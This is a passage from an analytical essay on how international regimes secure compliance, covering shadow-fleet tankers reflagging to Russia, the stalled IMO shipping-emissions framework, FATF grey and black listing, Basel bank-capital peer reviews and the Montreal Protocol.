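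The move to the Russian flag also makes further boardings harder. Ukraine's foreign ministry counted 140 shadow-fleet tankers that switched to it in 2026, and EU officials estimate that half the ships on their sanctions list now fly it, according to Infokava's *About 40 countries agree in Paris to step up pressure* (2026). A foreign navy can no longer board a tanker on suspicion of being stateless once it has a genuine Russian registration. Russia is also willing to protect such ships. In May 2025 it sent a fighter jet when Estonia's navy tried to divert a tanker for inspection, and Estonia gave up, according to The National's *EU naval force boards Russian shadow-fleet tanker in Arabian Sea* (2026).

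European governments have therefore made it riskier for ships to fly false flags, but they have not stopped the oil shipments. Russia is now openly responsible for more of the fleet, but it does not want to keep those ships in port.

### The net-zero vote

Opponents blocked the IMO's climate rules before any inspector could enforce them. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework for ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of shipping's greenhouse gas emissions. The draft set two tiers of limits on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. A ship that exceeded them would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on the size of the excess. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

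Before the vote on final adoption that October, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the fee. Governments then approved a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose the fee, but the threats probably changed some votes, since the IMO had approved the draft only six months earlier.

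A state can avoid being bound by a MARPOL amendment by objecting to it. An objection would not have fully protected American shipowners, because countries that accepted the amendment would have applied it to American ships in their ports under the "no more favourable treatment" rule. This may be one reason the United States tried to stop the framework instead of just staying out. It threatened market-access sanctions, which usually help to enforce rules, to prevent a new one from being adopted.

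In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the Net-Zero Framework. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates among the other opponents. In Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026), environmental groups also named Panama and Liberia, which register much of the world's fleet, as opponents. The spring meeting left the draft unchanged, but five days of talks in November produced no agreed text. Several delegations argued that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not include compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

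The IMO had set aside 4 December for a vote but used the day to continue its regular committee meeting. Members agreed only on an outline for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two tiers with a single path that would split at an unspecified later date. The outline also includes an option, based on a proposal from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, to let shipping companies invest in clean projects instead of paying into the fund. Companies could then earn a return on the money they owed for missing their targets.

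The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines and set up verification later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, because flag states that opposed the rules would still have to certify their own ships. But most members, including the EU, China and Brazil, supported the framework, and seeking unity gave a minority the power to delay and weaken it. Pacific island states had already compromised by dropping their demand for a flat levy on all emissions. Tuvalu now says it may take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

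Talks resume on 31 March 2027, and a one-day committee meeting follows on 8 April, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Lloyd's Register* (2026). Under the current outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to start complying in 2030.

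## Money-laundering rules and the FATF lists

The FATF puts pressure on governments much as port inspectors do on shipowners, by making business abroad harder for those who fall short, but it does so without a treaty. It began as one of several anti-drug measures in the G7's 1989 Paris summit declaration, reproduced by The American Presidency Project. The G7 leaders asked for a "financial action task force" to study how criminals used banks and to report by April 1990.

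FATF's first 16 members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other, mostly European, governments. They wrote 40 Recommendations within a year and began checking their own compliance in 1991, according to FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). The mandate expanded to include terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. The task force remained officially temporary until 2019.

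The FATF now has 40 members, but about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Most did so through nine regional bodies, the first of which dates from the early 1990s. These bodies endorse the Recommendations and evaluate their own members. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use the same standards when they assess a country.

Pressure also played a part. In 2000 the FATF began to name "non-cooperative" countries, most of which had no say in its rules. It named 23 in all and removed the last one after that country made the required reforms. Russia and Israel were on the first list, and both later became members. A government cannot avoid attention by not joining, because FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists failure to join a regional body as a reason to review a country.

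### Scoring a country

Under the Recommendations, countries should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing. They should require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit. Estate agents, lawyers, casinos and dealers in precious metals have similar duties. The authorities should also be able to find out who really owns a company and to freeze terrorists' assets without delay.

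In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries assess how well a government does all this. They first review its laws, then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing regulators, police, prosecutors and private firms. The government comments on the draft report, which then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all members. Other delegations can challenge the scores before the members adopt the report by consensus. Canada's and Türkiye's reports went through the plenary in June 2026. FATF (2026) scheduled publication for September or October, after a further check on quality and consistency.

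The report contains two sets of scores, one for legal compliance and one for effectiveness. For legal compliance, the assessors rate the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the 40 Recommendations. For effectiveness, they look at 11 results that the rules should produce, such as convictions for money laundering, and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country can therefore score well on its laws but badly on how it uses them. Under the round of evaluations now in progress, each country also gets a list of priority reforms to complete within three years.

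### On and off the lists

Bad scores start a review. The usual triggers are:

- one of the two lower legal ratings on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations;
- one of the two lower legal ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 results, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on at least six of the 11.

A member or a regional body can also nominate a country because of a specific threat, whatever its scores.

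After a bad evaluation, the government normally has a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF negotiates an action plan with it, asks its political leaders for a commitment and puts the country on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The country then reports on its progress, usually at the plenaries in February, June and October. When the FATF decides the plan is substantially complete, it sends a team to check that the reforms are real and likely to last. If the team confirms this, the next plenary takes the country off the list.

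Côte d'Ivoire went through these steps in two years. The FATF put it on the list in October 2024, judged its plan substantially complete in June 2026, and removed it on 30 October, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reported. Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the list on the same day.

The black list is for countries with more serious failings. For these the FATF asks all governments to make their banks apply stricter checks, and in the worst cases to take countermeasures, such as closing the branches of the country's banks. After the October 2026 plenary the lists were as follows:

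| List | What the FATF asks of other governments | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |
| Black | Stricter checks | Myanmar |
| Grey | Take the listing into account when judging risk | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |

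Two of these countries could soon be worse off. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) says the FATF will consider countermeasures against Myanmar, where criminals run huge online scam operations, if the country does not make further progress by February 2027. Vietnam has the same deadline to show tangible improvement.

### Why banks react

The FATF does not ask banks to treat every customer from a grey-listed country with extra suspicion, and it discourages them from dropping whole groups of customers. Many banks drop whole groups anyway. Trager (2026), who proposes an AI body modelled partly on the FATF, explains that a bank that mishandles a risky client may face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars.

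Dollar clearing matters because most banks outside the United States cannot settle dollar payments themselves. They hold accounts at large banks, often in New York, which make the payments for them. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay American authorities almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions and temporarily lost the right to clear some dollar payments. In 2024 TD Bank of Canada agreed to pay them about $3 billion over money-laundering failures at its American business.

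Small countries suffer most because their banks bring in too little revenue to justify even a small risk of a fine, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a New York bank earns $300,000 a year from a small bank in a grey-listed country and spends $100,000 a year checking its payments. If a serious lapse would cost $200 million in fines, the account is worth keeping only if the chance of a lapse is below 0.1 percent a year. For a large foreign bank that brings in $30 million a year and costs $1 million to check, the limit is 14.5 percent. The New York bank may therefore drop the small bank even if it doesn't believe the small bank has done anything wrong.

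National laws add to the effect. The EU keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and European banks must apply stricter checks to transactions that involve them. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, by the law firm White & Case, found that 88 percent of FATF-listed countries were also on the EU list. The EU can be slow to remove a country. In mid-November 2026, Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were still on its list after the FATF had removed them from its own, according to Мінфін's *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026). Bulgaria, the fourth country the FATF removed, was not on the EU list because the EU lists only countries outside the EU.

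When a country is grey-listed, US banks have to weigh the risk of customers connected to it and be ready to defend their decisions to a regulator. They do not automatically have to apply stricter checks to every such customer, but having to defend their decisions may be enough to make them cautious.

### South Africa's 32 months

South Africa has been a FATF member since 2003 and has large, sophisticated banks. But its evaluation, published in October 2021, gave it one of the two lower legal ratings on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, the minimum that triggers a review. The country was also recovering from "state capture", a decade in which politically connected businesspeople had looted state companies, and prosecutors had convicted few of those involved.

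The government had until October 2022 to improve. Parliament rushed two laws through that December. One amended five acts, partly to make companies and trusts record their real owners. The other tightened the law on terrorism. An early draft would have made every charity register with the state, but charities objected, and the final version covered mainly those that operate abroad or send money there.

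This was too late and, in the FATF's view, not enough. On 24 February 2023, the FATF put South Africa on the grey list with a 22-item action plan. The South African Treasury expected a limited effect on the economy because none of the items concerned the precautions banks took.

By February 2025 South Africa had dealt with 20 of the items. The last two required it to show a sustained rise in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering and of terrorist financing. It satisfied the FATF on both in June, hosted the inspection team in July and left the list on 24 October 2025.

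South Africa passed its main laws before it was put on the FATF list, while it was trying to avoid being listed. Listing probably did more for the slower work of the police and prosecutors. But the government also had strong domestic reasons to pursue the looters, so not all of that progress was due to the FATF.

### Evidence on the effects of listing

The FATF calls its lists effective and cites the number of countries that have left them. By October 2024 it had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112, of which 85 had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. That rate is high, but the FATF itself decides when a country has done enough, and some of these governments would have changed their laws anyway.

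A better comparison comes from the political scientist Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). It found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime, in the form the FATF requires, sooner than unlisted countries did. Morse attributes this to banks and investors, who treat the list as information about risk, and argues that listing has the most effect on governments that compete for foreign capital. But the FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so they have more laws left to pass, and it also gives them a detailed plan and regular deadlines. Any of these could speed up legislation even if no bank reacted.

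In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold, two IMF economists, studied 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They also estimated declines of 3.0 percent of GDP in foreign direct investment, 2.9 percent in purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6 percent in other flows, such as bank loans. They used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for.

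That is a huge effect for a list that formally requires so little of banks, and other researchers have found much smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It found that after a listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10 percent, while the number it sent did not change. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) looked at international bank flows for 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no general effect of being listed.

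The studies measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. A country could receive 10 percent fewer payments and lose a much larger share of its new investment. But a country is often listed during a political or banking crisis that would frighten investors anyway, and statistical controls may not remove all of the crisis's effect, so the IMF figure is probably too high as an estimate of the effect of listing alone.

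Governments may still act out of fear of being listed, even if they overestimate the losses. If that fear leads them to pass laws during the one-year grace period, as South Africa did, studies that compare listed with unlisted countries will miss part of the effect.

The black list has a much poorer record, because the governments on it have the least to lose. American and UN sanctions had already cut North Korea and Iran off from most foreign banks. North Korea has not fixed its main deficiencies. Iran has taken some steps, including a framework for handling foreign requests to freeze assets, but has not carried out most of the plan it accepted in 2016, according to *International cooperation* (FIN-FSA, 2026), the Finnish financial regulator's page summarising each plenary.

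### Laws on paper

Critics say that governments pass the required laws to satisfy the FATF and then neglect them. The FATF's own scores give this claim some support. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that most did far worse on effectiveness. Aviation audits show the same gap between writing a law and hiring people to enforce it.

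For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman directly tested compliance with the rule on company ownership. Posing as consultants, they emailed about 3,700 firms in over 180 countries, sending more than 7,400 emails in all, and asked each firm to set up a company for them. International standards require such firms to verify the customer's identity. In almost half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any. Firms were no more careful when the emails mentioned the international rules.

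In its defence, the FATF noticed the problem and began scoring effectiveness in 2013. Its action plans now ask for results as well as laws. In its *grey list* (2026), for example, the FATF tells Kenya to increase money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, and Cameroon to get better at seizing criminal property. South Africa could not leave the list until it had produced more cases.

This is a good answer to the charge that passing a statute is enough to get a country off the list. But it does not show that less money is laundered, since prosecutors can bring more cases without much affecting organised crime. Nobody can measure the total laundered directly. In 1998 the head of the IMF put it at 2 to 5 percent of world GDP, and there is still no reliable series showing whether it has risen or fallen. A 2011 UN study estimated that the authorities seized less than 1 percent of criminal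 proceeds. In Raustiala's terms, the FATF can show a great deal of compliance but very little evidence of effectiveness.

### Charities and poor countries

Because terrorists have sometimes raised money through charities, the FATF asks governments to supervise the charities most at risk of this. Some governments have used this as an excuse to control their critics. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law whose title referred to weapons of mass destruction, but only a few of its articles dealt with that subject. Others let the interior minister suspend the officials of associations and let courts replace them. The FATF still put Türkiye on its grey list ten months later, and told it to stop disrupting legitimate charities.

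The FATF has since revised its standards to discourage such laws. In June 2026 it also changed its rule on terrorist assets so that sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. Governments can no longer use the standards as an excuse for restricting charities, though those that want to silence charities can find another excuse. The changes also do little to stop a bank from refusing a charity's transfer to Syria because the fee is not worth the risk.

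Poor countries have a broader complaint. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, warns that listing can reduce foreign aid as well as private finance, which hurts aid-dependent countries most. Many poor countries cannot do what the FATF asks. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the least developed countries' effectiveness scores were low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Haiti has been on the list since 2021 and has missed every deadline in its plan. Armed gangs control much of its capital, so further pressure from foreign banks seems unlikely to achieve much there.

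The FATF has accepted much of this argument. Under criteria it announced in October 2024 (FATF 2024), it prioritizes its own members, rich countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets for review. It normally reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and it can give those it reviews two years to improve instead of one. It expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

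Sub-Saharan Africa's share of the grey list has already fallen. In early 2025 the region had more than half of the grey-listed countries, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), a Swiss anti-corruption organisation. After October 2026 it had only four of the 18 (Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan). Most of that change came from countries that finished their plans, such as Nigeria, Mozambique and South Africa, so it is too early to credit the new criteria.

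### Members and outsiders

None of the 18 countries on the grey list is a FATF member. Outsiders suspect that members treat each other leniently, because members write the rules, supply many of the assessors and vote on the results.

FATF members are sometimes listed too. Iceland was on the grey list for about a year, Türkiye for about three years and South Africa for almost three, all while they were members. Members also tend to be richer than non-members, so they would score better even without favouritism.

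The United States received the lowest rating for its rules on company ownership in its 2016 evaluation, a serious gap in a country where foreigners can easily register companies. It had too few bad ratings elsewhere to trigger a review. This does not prove that anyone bent the rules, because a country can avoid review despite one very large failure when the scoring system counts failures. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies. Findley and colleagues had found that firms in the United States and other rich countries were less likely to ask for identification than firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure from lists for years. The plenary adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026, and the report is due in December.

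### Russia

Russia is the best test of whether membership protects a country. In its 2019 anniversary history, the FATF presented Russia as a success that had gone from the first list in 2000 to being a valued member. On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia became the first member the FATF had ever suspended. The FATF said the reason was that the war violated its principles, not that Russia's money-laundering laws were weak.

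Suspension took away Russia's seat in FATF meetings, but Russia stayed in the Eurasian regional body and was still bound by its commitment to the FATF standards. The suspension gave banks no new instructions. Russia's financial watchdog said it created no obligations or restrictions for banks in Russia or abroad, according to TASS's *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists*.

Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on the black list, the penalty that would matter. It cites Russia's financial and military dealings with North Korea and Iran, its support for mercenaries such as the Wagner Group, and its use of cryptocurrency to launder the proceeds of looting in Ukraine. The FATF refused again in October 2024. Ukrainska Pravda's *Global financial watchdog FATF once again refuses to include Russia* (2024), citing Reuters, reported that China, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa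 and Brazil were opposed. All five are members, and the FATF decides by consensus.

The FATF's rules allow a member to nominate a country because of a specific threat, regardless of its scores, and Russia's trade with blacklisted North Korea seems a good reason to use them. There is still a respectable argument for refusing to blacklist Russia. The lists are supposed to measure defences against illicit finance, and Russia's had scored fairly well. Banks might take the lists less seriously if members could blacklist a country over a war, because the lists would start to look like foreign policy. But a small country with the same trading partners and no allies in the plenary would probably have found it much harder to stay off.

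The matter has since lost urgency. In June 2026 the FATF noted in one sentence that the suspension still stood. OBOZ.UA's *Почему Россия выпала из поля зрения FATF* (2026) complained that the FATF no longer issued the separate statements on Russia it had regularly issued from 2022 to 2024, and put much of the blame on Ukraine's financial monitoring agency. The EU has put Russia on its own list without waiting for consensus, so European banks must now apply the stricter checks that the FATF has declined to require worldwide.

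## Bank capital rules and the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has even less formal power than the FATF. It has no treaty, no inspectors and no list of countries for banks to treat with caution. The central banks of a group of rich countries set it up in 1974. It now has 45 members, all central banks or bank regulators, from 28 jurisdictions that hold 90 percent of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*. The members agree on minimum standards for banks that operate internationally, and each jurisdiction then decides whether to write them into its own rules.

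The Basel Committee's best-known standards set a minimum capital ratio. This ratio is a bank's capital (the money its owners lose before depositors lose anything) divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $12 million of capital, $100 million of business loans counted in full and $100 million of mortgages counted at half has a ratio of 12 ÷ 150, or 8 percent.

A government that sets a low capital minimum can help its banks undercut foreign rivals, but if one of those banks fails, the losses may spread abroad. Each government therefore has a reason to want the others to be strict. The Basel Committee's members agreed on their first standard, Basel I, in 1988. Basel II, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, they agreed on the stricter Basel III in 2010 and completed it in 2017.

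### How members grade one another

Members of the Basel Committee have reviewed one another's rules since 2012. The Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the procedure, which takes about a year. The jurisdiction under review first compares its rules with the Basel standard. Experts from other members then check the comparison line by line. When they find a difference, they estimate how much it changes the reported ratios of a sample of banks, which normally hold at least 60 percent of the relevant banking assets. They also assess whether a difference that is harmless now could matter within three years.

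A jurisdiction can improve its grade by correcting its rules before a cut-off date, usually two to three months before publication. Stricter rules in one area don't make up for weaker ones in another. The Committee approves the report by consensus, and the jurisdiction under review takes no part in the decision.

| Grade | Effect of the differences on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
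| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard |

Until October 2025 the third grade was "materially non-compliant". The Committee changed the name for clarity, though the new one also sounds milder.

A bad grade carries no penalty beyond publicity. Members have still corrected most of the 98 flaws that early reviews found, although some were slow to do so, according to Risk.net's *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*. That is a fairly good record for a system without sanctions. But reviewers look only at the rules, and under the handbook they need not check whether banks follow a rule that matches the standard. A government could therefore get the top grade for rules it never enforced.

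### Basel II in the United States

The United States promoted Basel II and then adopted it late and only in part. From 1998, Federal Reserve officials argued that Basel I no longer captured the risks of the largest banks. But in 2003, American regulators decided to apply the new rules to only about a dozen large banks and leave some 7,000 others under Basel I (Quaglia 2019, *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance*).

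A 2005 study estimated that Basel II would lower large American banks' capital requirements by about 15 percent on average, and by more than 26 percent for half of them. Small banks complained that this would give their biggest competitors an advantage. Several members of Congress and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation worried about financial stability. Regulators issued the rules in December 2007, after the agreed deadline, and limited how far requirements could fall. American banks were not yet using Basel II when the financial crisis came.

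This delay may have done more good than harm. If the study was right, prompt compliance would have let the largest American banks enter the crisis with less capital.

### Europe and Basel III

The EU adopted Basel II in 2006 with little trouble but departed from Basel III. During the negotiations, continental European banks asked for a lower risk weight on loans to small firms and a broader definition of capital. They also wanted groups that own insurers to be allowed to count the same capital twice. The Committee turned them down. The banks then lobbied the European Parliament and their own governments, and won some of these changes when the EU wrote the standard into law.

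In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, and the American rules "largely compliant". Basel III is meant only for banks that operate internationally. The EU applies it to all its banks, but this wider coverage could not offset the weaker provisions in its rules. Despite the low grade, the EU still has its discount for small-business loans.

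### The final rules, late again

The last parts of Basel III were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2025 most members had published their rules, and almost all had said that banks would have to apply them by April 2027, according to the Basel Committee. Russia had not updated its entry since September 2021.

The United States was among the members without final rules. In July 2023 its regulators proposed a version that went beyond the international standard and would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20 percent. It failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

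In March 2026 the regulators proposed a replacement that would lower requirements instead. The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements For* (2026), gives estimated cuts of up to 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for regional banks and 7.8 percent for community banks. As of 1 December 2026, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). It was also asking a court to dismiss a lawsuit that accused Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to shape the proposal. It argued that the suit was premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026).

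Other members changed their plans in response to the American delay. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the rules in Britain by a year, to January 2027, partly because it was unclear what the United States would do. The EU began to apply most of the rules in January 2025 but delayed those on losses from trading, a business in which its banks compete directly with American ones, until at least January 2027, according to Liyanage of the website Catenaa.

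Unlike a retaliatory tariff, a matching delay does little to deter a breach. By matching the American delay, Britain and the EU spared their own banks a disadvantage but did little harm to American banks. Their delays also weakened the standard in two more jurisdictions.

The Committee has since added a little pressure. Any member that has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted capital by 1 January 2028 will automatically be graded "non-compliant" until it does. The United States can avoid the automatic grade by publishing its rules in time, even if reviewers later find serious faults in them.

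### Why the authors of the rules don't follow them

Chayes and Chayes argue that states tend to keep agreements partly because they helped write them. In bank regulation, some people within a state write the agreement and others have to comply with it. Quaglia's explanation begins with the negotiations in Basel, where regulators meet without a formal mandate from their legislatures. The talks on Basel II began in 1999, but neither Congress nor the European Parliament held a hearing on them until February 2003. Large international banks, by contrast, were involved from the start, and the Committee relied on their technical knowledge.

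When countries implement the standard, politicians take an interest and other groups have more influence. In the United States, small banks operate in many congressional districts, while the largest are concentrated in a few states. In 2012 more than 50 senators from both parties warned regulators about the effect of Basel III on community banks, which then won relief from parts of it. In Europe, banks allied with small-business associations that feared more expensive loans.

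The account also explains why the EU accepted Basel II when the United States did not. Small European banks could use a simple version of the new risk models, and a study predicted changes in capital between a 3 percent fall and a 2 percent rise, so nobody stood to lose enough to organise against it.

Recent American events fit Quaglia's account less well. In that account, large banks do well in Basel and struggle at home, but large banks led the successful campaign against the 2023 proposal. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, they persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. Part of what they opposed was an American addition to the Basel standard rather than the standard itself. Still, the campaign suggests that the important divide is between regulators and elected politicians, and that any well-organised group of banks can exploit it.

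### Adoption outside the Committee

Most governments have no seat on the Committee and no duty to follow its standards. Yet by the late 1990s more than 100 countries outside it had based their rules on Basel I, with encouragement from the IMF and the World Bank. Nobody ran a similar campaign for Basel II, which is far more complex and costly to apply. The IMF advised Belize against adopting it but urged French-speaking West Africa to do so.

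Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, studied why Basel II spread beyond the Committee's members. They divided it into ten components and counted how many had been adopted by each of 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee, relying mostly on regulators' own survey responses. By 2015, 71 jurisdictions had adopted at least one component. The average was only about 3.5, and most chose the simpler components, though Bolivia and Serbia reported adopting all ten.

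They hypothesize that regulators follow the particular countries they have ties with, so those ties matter more than a country's openness to the world economy. In 2008 Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, which had made considerable progress with the Basel standards. Madagascar's came from France, Mauritius and Mali, the last two of which had adopted much less. Colombia had adopted six components of the standards and Madagascar one.

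Jones and Zeitz tested four kinds of tie:

- **Foreign banks coming in.** A regulator that uses the same rules as a foreign bank's home supervisor can communicate with that supervisor more easily. Vietnamese regulators gave this as a reason for adopting Basel II.
- **Domestic banks going abroad.** Host regulators want to know that a bank is well supervised at home. The Federal Reserve can license a foreign bank only if it is, and in the 2000s American and European regulators commonly judged this by the Basel standards. Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I partly for fear that foreign markets would shut out their banks.
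- **Networks of regulators.** Officials who meet regularly learn from one another, and an official who follows common practice is easier to defend if a bank later fails.
- **Competition for capital.** Investors and rating agencies may treat the standards as a sign of sound banks, so a government may not want to fall behind countries that attract the same investors.

For each country and each kind of tie, Jones and Zeitz calculated the average number of components that the connected countries had adopted a year earlier. If a country's banks operated in two places, one with four components and the other with eight, its figure for that tie was six. They then estimated how a country's own adoption changed with each figure, holding constant the other ties, the region, corruption, the size of the financial sector, recent IMF agreements and other factors. The table shows how many more components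 a country had adopted for each extra one among its connections:

| Tie | 2008 (96 countries) | 2013 (65 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign banks coming in | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Domestic banks going abroad | 0.57 | No clear effect |
| Networks of regulators | 1.09 | No clear effect |
| Competition for capital | No clear effect | 0.28 |

Trade ties, which Jones and Zeitz included as a check, had no clear effect in either year. This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect general economic integration.

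The two columns differ on which ties matter, and Jones and Zeitz attribute this to a change in the sample. The Committee expanded in 2009 to include Brazil, China, South Korea and others, so the 2013 figures cover smaller economies, few of which have banks seeking to expand abroad. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the effect of banks going abroad may have come mostly from countries already close to the core. The effect of networks held up better under other statistical methods, but regulators who already think alike may be more likely to join the same network.

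### Rules on paper

A count of adopted components doesn't measure whether anyone applies them. Andrew Walter, a political economist who studied East Asian governments after the region's 1997–98 financial crisis, uses the term "mock compliance" for governments adopting an international standard and then not enforcing it. Governments are most tempted to do this when real compliance would be expensive for powerful local firms and outsiders can't easily see whether the standard is enforced.

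Bank capital rules are easy to evade this way. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has $6 million of business loans that the borrowers will never repay. If its supervisor lets the bank keep those loans on its books at full value, the bank reports a capital ratio of 8 percent. If it wrote them off, it would have $6 million of capital against $144 million of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of about 4.2 percent. The written rule is the same in both cases, and a foreign investor would need access to the loan files to tell the difference.

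Jones and Zeitz accept that their data can't separate real from mock compliance. They also note that researchers have documented mock compliance among the Committee's own members, so it is not limited to poor or distant countries. The IMF and the World Bank examine how supervisors work in practice, which the Committee's peer reviews leave out.

Besides mock compliance, another reason to be wary of high adoption figures is that a government may faithfully apply a rule that does little for a country with small, simple banks. Jones and Zeitz warn that competition and concern for reputation can push regulators into adopting standards that don't suit them. The low average is reassuring in this respect, since most governments adopted only the parts they could manage.

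### How voluntary the standards are

The Basel standards are voluntary in law, but a bank that wants a licence in New York or money from foreign investors has less choice about following them. The spread of the standards is therefore poor evidence that governments will adopt a standard on its merits alone. Jones and Zeitz compared countries whose connections had adopted many components of the standards with countries whose connections had adopted few. A test of a purely voluntary standard would need to estimate what a country with no such connections would do, which was not their aim.

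Basel III's influence on member countries is hard to separate from that of the 2008 crisis, which gave governments their own reasons to demand more capital. Congress ordered American regulators to strengthen capital requirements in July 2010, five months before the Committee agreed on Basel III. The standard probably did more to make national rules similar than to make them strict. Even that influence depended on continued political support at home, and by 2026 American regulators were using the final Basel III reforms as an occasion to lower requirements.

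## Ozone-depleting chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the only one of these bodies that every state has joined. Its 198 parties include North Korea, Israel and all five permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar gases, which companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

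The 1987 text was much weaker than the present one, requiring industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The parties then tightened it repeatedly. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) describes two ways to do this. An amendment can add new gases but binds only the states that ratify it, while an adjustment speeds up the timetable for a gas already covered and binds every party automatically. By 1992 the parties had used adjustments to bring forward the phase-out of CFCs in industrial countries to 1 January 1996.

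### Why every state joined

Developing countries got more time. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled gases per person could increase their use at first, then cut it about ten years behind the industrial countries. They had until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

Developing countries also get help paying for compliance. Since 1991, industrial countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra costs, such as refitting a refrigerator factory to use a different gas. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that spends the money.

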